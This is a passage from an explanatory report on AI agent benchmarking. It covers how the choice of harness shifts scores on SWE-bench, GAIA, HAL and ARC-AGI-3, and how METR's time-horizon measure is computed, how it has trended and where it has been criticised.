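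When something goes wrong, the harness can retry automatically or leave the problem to the model. In ComtradeBench, which tests downloading trade records, GPT-4o sometimes asked for page 0 of the data, which was off by one. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated one such task 30 times. GPT-4o succeeded in all 14 runs where it tried another page number and failed in all 16 where it didn't. A harness that corrected the number would probably have turned the 16 failures into successes, but the score would then no longer have measured whether GPT-4o can recover from its own mistake.

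The harness also determines when a run is over. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, often ended with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user to reply. The harness can end the run there, so that the agent is scored on what it has finished, or it can reply "keep going" and give the agent another chance. METR thinks prompts against giving up early could moderately improve results. Allowing the agent more tokens (short pieces of text) doesn't always help, though. When METR raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

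### Three things a score can describe

People use agent scores to talk about three different things: a model, a model in a given harness, and a product as deployed.

Nearly every benchmark run measures a model in a particular harness. A deployed product also includes things like the customer's data, the agent's permissions, and a user who answers questions and corrects mistakes. People mostly check in on Codex and Claude Code while using them, so a benchmark run with no user present tests the same software in an unusual situation.

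Nobody can observe a model's ability as an agent directly, because a model can't act without some harness. A claim about the model alone is a claim about how it would do across many harnesses, and there is more than one way to summarize that. An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues shows why the choice of summary matters. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. The minimal harness didn't retry or shorten the record. The improved harness did both, and the full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The first three columns of numbers are the success rates, in percent.

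| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

A different model scores highest in each harness. GPT-5.4 has the highest average score, while GLM-5.1 has the highest single score. Which model is best therefore depends on whether the comparison uses a typical harness or the most favorable one.

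We shouldn't read much into the order of these models. Kimi K2.6 leads in the improved harness by half a percentage point, which is one run out of 200. The researchers count six reversals among nine comparisons, each of two models in two harnesses, but three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance. The effect of the harness is better supported, since every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one.

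The variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. The researchers take this as support for their thesis that the harness often matters more than the model when models are similarly strong and tasks are long. However, they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which made a large ratio likely. They don't claim that the ratio holds generally.

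### How large harness effects are

Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness for that suite, and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took these figures from a page by the vendor Morph, and they acknowledge that public comparisons of this kind are not experiments. Different teams built the harnesses, which differ in many ways, so we can't tell which part of Claude Code helped.

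The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) are larger. HAL covers nine agent benchmarks and runs many of its models in more than one harness. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for software engineering, and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 of the 50 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. However, HAL is comparing a specialist harness with a generalist one here, and two good coding harnesses would probably differ much less.

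Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test and registered its hypotheses in advance. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which has to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. The study used 53 easier and 86 harder questions, five models and three attempts per question, in these harnesses:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.
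- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model takes three roles in turn: dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing the work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without any tools and then carries it out.

The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. These figures leave out runs affected by a bug in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, but understates how well Opus did in the two planning harnesses, because the bug mostly affected them. Leaving the runs out may overstate how well it did there, if the bug occurred more often on questions that needed a lot of web research.

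The harnesses also had different tools, with a web browser in ReAct and web search and a text editor in the other two. Opus did much better in both planning harnesses than in ReAct, which could be due to the planning or to the tools. Either way, the harness affected the score, but the result isn't good evidence that planning helps. The clearest evidence about structure comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% in planner-then-executor, well below its score in Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools.

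One of the study's predictions was that more capable models would depend less on the harness. With the bug-affected runs left out, the gaps between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models were:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder questions | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. In a statistical model of both difficulty levels together, Opus also gained more from the planning harnesses than most other models did, so Starace rejected the prediction. On the harder questions, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct for the Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

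Some reported gaps could be noise. The 0.267 difference between τ-bench harnesses comes from Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who ran three models once on each of 15 tasks in each of four harnesses, so the difference amounts to four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another, but none of the differences between harnesses were statistically significant, and the researchers offer them only as estimates.

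METR tested whether the choice of harness changes a model's time horizon and didn't find an effect. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Triframe is METR's own harness, in which several copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and only the top-rated action is carried out. METR then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two performed about equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the commercial product did worse.

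Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 almost ten extra points on SWE-bench Pro but no measurable advantage on METR's tasks, which is surprising. One possible reason is that ReAct is a better harness than SEAL. Another is that METR's tasks differ from the repository work that companies design their coding agents for. METR also points out that its adapted versions of the two products were still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might have done better in that harness than the ordinary GPT-5. The lack of a significant difference counts against the common suspicion that METR's results are far too low because it uses plain harnesses, though it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

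The broadest evidence comes from Hardy and colleagues, who analyzed 29,923 runs from HAL, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They could not tell whether, overall, scores varied more between models or between harnesses. This is a useful check on the 7.8 ratio because HAL's models differ much more in ability than three models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

They did find signs that harnesses change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in each of two harnesses, but only 40 in both. The harnesses tie on the leaderboard, although the outcome depended on the harness for 40 tasks and the model can solve 80 in one harness or the other. In HAL's data, there is an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. Failing a task in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model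 can't do it.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the results and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

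| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

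The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It shows the model all the information needed to play, and the model has to write anything it needs to remember in visible notes. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays when it has to manage its own memory through an interface that OpenAI didn't design.

The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays the games using these memory features, which OpenAI built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the features contain no information about the games and that any developer can use them.

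The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort. Effort changes scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score is 96.7%. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to think hard again every time, while one that remembers its plan can carry it out. That doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort.

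Confusion began when people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. We don't have a Provider Adapter score for Sol on the hidden games, but it scored 38.3% with similar settings on the public games, which suggests that Astra also improved a great deal with the Provider Adapter.

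Both the 62.7% and 99.9% scores reflect Astra's ability. The people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

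### The case for a standard harness, and its weak point

The argument for a standard harness goes like this:

1. The purpose of the comparison is to find out which model is better.
2. A score depends on the model and the harness together.
3. If two models run in different harnesses, a gap between their scores could come from either.
4. If they run in the same harness, with the same tasks, budget and scoring rule, the harness can't be responsible for the gap.
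5. So evaluators who want to compare models should run all of them in one standard harness.

Premise 4 is the weak one. Using the same harness for every model removes differences between harnesses, but that harness can still suit one model better than another. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, making either harness the standard would understate what one of these models can do. METR used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

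A minimal harness isn't neutral, because leaving a feature out is also a design choice. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries. A harness without these features reduces such a model's performance more than that of a model trained to work without them. OpenAI benefits from this objection, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it.

ARC Prize has a good reason to bar specially built harnesses from its main leaderboard, because they can add human knowledge of the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness handwritten for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness supplied a strategy that the model couldn't have found itself. This is a strong argument against harnesses with task-specific strategies, but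 not against general memory features, which are as useful in a new game as in an old one.

So testing models in a standard harness shows which model does better in that harness, which is a narrower question than the one in premise 1. Evaluators can get closer to the original question in several ways.

**Several harnesses.** Evaluators can run every model in a number of harnesses and average the results. Hardy and colleagues give a formula for how reliably this ranks the models:

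reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mt/t + V_mh/h + V_r/(t × h)).

Here V_m is the variance from lasting differences between models, V_mt is the variance from models suiting different tasks, V_mh is the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and V_r is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t and the number of harnesses is h. If a harness helps all models equally, its effect doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves their order unchanged. Adding tasks doesn't reduce V_mh/h, so a larger suite can't make up for having a single harness. If V_m and V_mh are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks there are. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8.

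In HAL's data, two harnesses on the same benchmark sometimes produce similar rankings and sometimes very different ones. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement at 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, where 1 is perfect. But most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, and the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

**Equal elicitation effort.** Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance by improving its prompts, tools, budget and harness. Instead of giving every model the same software, evaluators can put the same amount of elicitation work into each one. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Effort is hard to equalize. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of engineering time on the harnesses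 for two of their models and less on the others. Even equal time may not be fair if the engineers already know one company's models well. Evaluators also need to do this work on separate practice tasks, or they will fit the harness to the test.

ARC Prize now publishes both its Standard and Provider Adapter scores, with labels. The gap between them shows how much a model depends on its company's software. When companies report their best result, one that tries fifty harnesses has an advantage over one that tries two. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. A claim like this needs an independent check on hidden games, because anyone can tune a harness to the public ones.

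**Disclosure.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every result to come with a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, the limits on steps and context, the retry rules, the checks on the model's work and the points where a person has to approve an action. They also recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. Disclosure takes little effort and makes results reproducible. But readers can't tell from a list of settings how many points each was worth, so they can see when a comparison is unfair but can't correct for it.

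I think the best default is a standard harness for every model plus a best result for each, with both harnesses disclosed.

### Which figure to use

The standard-harness score is the best starting point for comparing models, provided the lead is large. A two-point lead in one harness means little when switching harnesses changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. If a model also leads in other harnesses, it is reasonable to call it the better model. Someone who wants to know how well models cope with unfamiliar software may prefer the standard result even when it understates what some models can do.

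Safety assessors often want to know what somebody could do with a model. Attackers don't have to use the standard harness, and they can try several. Assessors should therefore use the best result that serious elicitation can get, and treat it as a lower bound, since somebody else may do better. On ARC-AGI-3, that result is 99.9%. It also makes sense to look at the tasks that the model solved in any harness, because it can solve different tasks in different harnesses.

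Testing whether an agent behaves safely in ordinary use is a separate task that requires the product's actual permissions and safeguards. Harness effects may be smaller for safety. According to Starace's summary, Gringras (2026) compared six models in four deployment setups on safety benchmarks and found only small harness effects when the test format stayed the same.

A buyer needs the success rate and cost of the product as deployed, preferably on the buyer's own work. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% right in planner-then-executor, at $0.23 per correct answer, and about 69% right in ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 per correct answer, although bug-affected runs account for some of that. A ranking of models alone would not show the 17-point improvement from running Gemini in a different framework.

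### Whether harness effects shrink as models improve

Some evidence suggests that better models need less help from their harnesses, in which case the problem of separating the two might go away. The gaps on GAIA's easier questions fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, and METR found that elaborate commercial harnesses gave strong models no clear advantage over a simple loop. Guo and colleagues describe a trend toward training models to plan, recover from errors and check their work, which should leave less for the harness to do.

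By contrast, Opus had the largest gap of any model on GAIA's harder questions, and Astra set records on ARC-AGI-3 in both harnesses, but its two scores still differed by at least 36 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. They also cite an automated method of improving harnesses that raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a suite of command-line tasks.

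Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the tasks. A harness makes no difference on tasks that the model would solve, or fail, in any harness. As models improve, harness effects should therefore shrink on an old suite and appear on harder tasks that have only just become solvable. This fits the results for Opus, which had a gap of 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the same harder questions, so differences between companies' models must matter as well.

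Training could also shrink or increase harness effects. A model that has learned to plan needs less help with planning, but one that has learned to rely on retained reasoning performs worse when a harness discards it. The evidence so far doesn't justify predicting that harness effects will disappear, and METR expects to keep repeating its comparison as new models come out.

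## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

A standard harness makes scores from different models easier to compare, but each score is still the percentage of tasks completed in one suite. METR instead reports a length of time. It measures how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates the human completion time at which an agent would succeed half the time. This is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. For example, METR predicts that an agent with a four-hour horizon will succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people four hours.

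### Why time

A difficulty scale for agents has to cover a very wide range of tasks. The easiest tasks in METR's suite are questions such as which of four files is a shell script, and the hardest are software projects that take a professional more than a day. A success rate stops being informative once agents solve nearly everything in a suite, but human completion time can put tasks that take seconds and tasks that take months on the same scale.

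Time also puts unlike tasks on one scale. In METR's suite, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency". Readers who have never seen the tasks can still make sense of the unit, since most people have some idea of what a colleague gets done in an hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compare the method to the Lexile Framework, which ties an abstract score for reading ability to something outside the test.

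Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the whole exercise rests on a flawed premise. Human completion time does not always match difficulty for machines. Counting the letter r in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, yet many language models got it wrong, while multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. The method therefore needs evidence that agents fail more often as human time goes up, at least on the kind of task in the suite.

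### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | What the tasks are like |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a developer's work, such as picking the right file |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
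| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research problems |

METR then timed skilled people on the tasks. These baseliners worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents and were asked to finish as quickly as they could. Their 807 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. Nearly all attempts at the very short tasks succeeded (236 of 249), but only about half of those at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks did (286 of 558).

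A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four, and it limits the influence of one very slow person. Leaving out failed attempts is one of several sources of error in the human times. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves, and gave every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours because people work on those for a fixed time.

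Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks award partial credit, so Kwa and colleagues used the human baselines to set a pass mark. On HCAST, an agent passed if it reached the target score that the baseliners had worked towards. On RE-Bench, it had to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

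success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The term log2(h/t) is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. For a task as long as the horizon, this number is zero and the formula gives 50%. METR fits h and b to the agent's results, so it can estimate a horizon of four hours even if no task in the suite takes exactly four hours.

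Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 0.8. This happens when b · log2(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 doublings shorter than four hours. Four hours divided by 2^1.98 is about 61 minutes. The same calculation works for any length:

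| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 61 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The slope in this example is realistic. Ord gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons as 59 and 15 minutes, which implies a slope of almost exactly 0.7. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

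The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. The agent in the example has a 99% horizon of two and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't publish such figures for real models because they would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and because a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

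### Misreadings of the horizon

An agent's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can run. METR reports that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go instead of improving it step by step. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore finish a four-hour task within an hour. It might also run all night on an easy task. METR also doesn't add up the times of separate jobs. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people or agents could do them in parallel. METR uses "long task" to mean one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals the next fault.

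An agent can still fail tasks that are shorter than its horizon. The agent in the example fails one in five tasks that take people an hour, and about one in twenty that take fifteen minutes.

An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks might solve half of them every time and the rest never, or it might have an even chance on each. Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every run, six runs at the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

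Nguyen and Fithian found across METR's data that tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. If an agent's chance of success depended only on human completion time, and its runs were independent, all of its runs at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. They had the same result in 83%. Trying again therefore won't help with many of the tasks that an agent fails.

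Ord considers a simple theory of why longer tasks are harder, in which an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 19 minutes, not far from the 15 minutes measured. But if all tasks shared a single half-life, results near the horizon would be far more mixed than METR sees, so differences between tasks must matter too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers can't identify the risk of failure within a task from a time-horizon curve and need repeated runs to do so.

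### The series up to November 2026

METR has published time horizons for models going back to 2019. The table lists some of the models that were leading when released. The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR, and the other figures are as Lee reported them in April 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
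| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These values come from more than one version of METR's suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three hours in the later chart that Lee describes, presumably because METR had changed the suite.

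Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted the data much worse than an exponential.

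They are more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the suite are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by varying how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more.

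The doubling time depends on the years included. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from models released in 2024 alone. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time on this suite was about 196 days over the whole period and 89 days from 2024 onwards. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of some recent models.

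By then the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The central estimates imply that the time horizon doubled every 3.4 months over the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be 4.8 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

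An invented suite shows why estimates become imprecise near the top. It has seven tasks. The easiest takes people 15 seconds and each of the others takes four times as long as the one before, so that the longest takes about 17 hours. With a slope of 0.7, the formula links the agent's average success rate to its horizon as follows:

| Average success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 minutes |
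| 64% | about 1 hour |
| 77% | about 4 hours |
| 89% | about 17 hours |
| 96% | about 68 hours |

In the middle of the scale, quadrupling the horizon corresponds to a rise of 13 or 14 percentage points in the success rate. Quadrupling it from 17 to 68 hours corresponds to a rise of only seven points, so a few lucky runs or faulty tasks can change the estimate by days. The 68-hour figure also depends on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the longest task in the suite, which nobody has checked.

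In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a measurement of "at least 16 hours". It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next major update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America also writes that the original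 plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original headline figure was seven months. Four months is roughly the pace of recent years.

The new doubling time is about 3.6 months according to secondhand accounts, but this figure should be treated as provisional. If it is about as precise as the original estimate, which had an error of about 19% either way, the true value could be from 2.9 to 4.3 months. The new figure would then not be evidence that progress has sped up since the four-month estimates. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain because they are estimated. If those estimates are too high, the time horizons calculated for the newest models will be too long and the doubling time too short.

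The choice between a doubling time of 3.6 months and one of 4 months also makes little difference to a forecast. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of work, takes 3.4 doublings. That would take roughly 12 months at the 3.6-month pace, 14 months at the 4-month pace, and two years at the original seven-month pace.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for agents

Kwa and colleagues found that, on METR's tasks, the logarithm of human completion time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates across tasks. They also noticed that success drops sharply between the tasks under a minute, which all come from SWAA, and the longer ones from HCAST. Some of the strong overall relationship could therefore come from differences between the two sources other than task length.

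METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve could bend anywhere, as long as it never went down.

Difficulty for agents rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human completion time at most task lengths, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. As a hypothetical example, difficulty might rise by one point with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a point in total. An agent would then need to improve by half a point to extend its time horizon from 2 minutes to 30, but by almost four points to multiply it by 15 again, to seven and a half hours. Nguyen and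 Fithian conclude from the real data that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend also improved predictions on unseen tasks, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their curves to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The new curves were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, although the improvement for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves almost coincide, so the finding casts little doubt on recent horizons within the range of the suite.

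It does matter for the longer tasks that METR is now adding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the current range. If there were another flat stretch, for example at one to two weeks, agents would get through it quickly, and the chart would show a sudden acceleration even though the agents hadn't improved unusually fast. A steep stretch would look like a slowdown.

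Gregory Lewis raises a more general doubt in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Benchmark data may show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. Measuring tasks by human completion time doesn't settle this. A four-hour task takes a human twice as long as a two-hour task, but it doesn't follow that an agent with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. The flat stretch shows how much differences in task length and differences in capability can diverge.

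### Other kinds of task

The evidence so far comes mostly from software tasks, but METR also compared horizons across several domains in 2025. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects a model's horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single model could have a horizon of hours for one kind of work and minutes or seconds for another. Nguyen and Fithian recount that on video-understanding tasks, METR found so little relationship between human time and AI success that it questioned whether a time horizon made sense. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time poorly predicted AI success on a broad range of workplace tasks.

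Agents' success rates can differ widely even between related jobs in one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

A weak relationship gives a small slope b in the formula. With a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.1, an agent would succeed at 60% of 15-minute tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The agent would still have a 50% horizon, but knowing how long a task takes people would hardly help predict whether the agent can do it. Evaluators who publish a horizon for a new domain should therefore also publish the slope or the entire curve.

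How researchers measure human time can also change the apparent speed of progress. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks with models from the same year. SWE-bench's human times are estimates for a developer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate how long an outsider would need, especially on the easier tasks. Suppose an easy task takes an outsider 20 minutes and a hard one takes two hours, a gap of 2.6 doublings. If the estimate for the easy task is 5 minutes and the estimate for the hard one is correct, the gap grows to 4.6 doublings. A model that advances from the easy task to the hard one seems to have improved much more than it has.

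### "The trend is already in the success rates"

Sceptics can object that METR did not need to time people doing the tasks. On this view, if every model attempts the same tasks, the share each model solves already shows steady progress and is enough to recover the trend.

There is a good mathematical reason to take this seriously. If all agents have the same slope, as in one version METR has tried, the best-fitting horizon for an agent is the one at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. Two agents with equal success rates on the suite therefore get equal horizons, whichever tasks they solved. In the table for the invented suite above, for example, an agent's success rate is enough to look up its horizon.

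Nguyen and Fithian found something close to this in METR's data. Their method gives each model an ability score, then converts that score into human time. After a simple change of scale, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian get by applying their own curve to the scores. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of ability without strictly being a record of time horizons, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

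But success rates alone can't provide the unit. In the invented suite, each task takes people four times as long as the one before. If each had taken only twice as long, the models' success rates could have been the same, but their horizons would have doubled half as often. A doubling time of four or seven months therefore depends partly on how long the tasks take people, as does the finding that longer tasks are harder for agents.

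A horizon can also be less sensitive to the mix of tasks than a success rate. In the invented example in the first section, the ranking of agents A and B by success rate reversed when the mix of short and long tasks changed. If each agent has its own slope, the formula gives a horizon of 59 minutes for A and 43 minutes for B on either suite.

So the objection is largely right about the shape of METR's trend, as long as the suite stays the same. Researchers need human times when they change the suite, compare it with another one, or describe progress in terms of work.

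### Estimating human times from models' results

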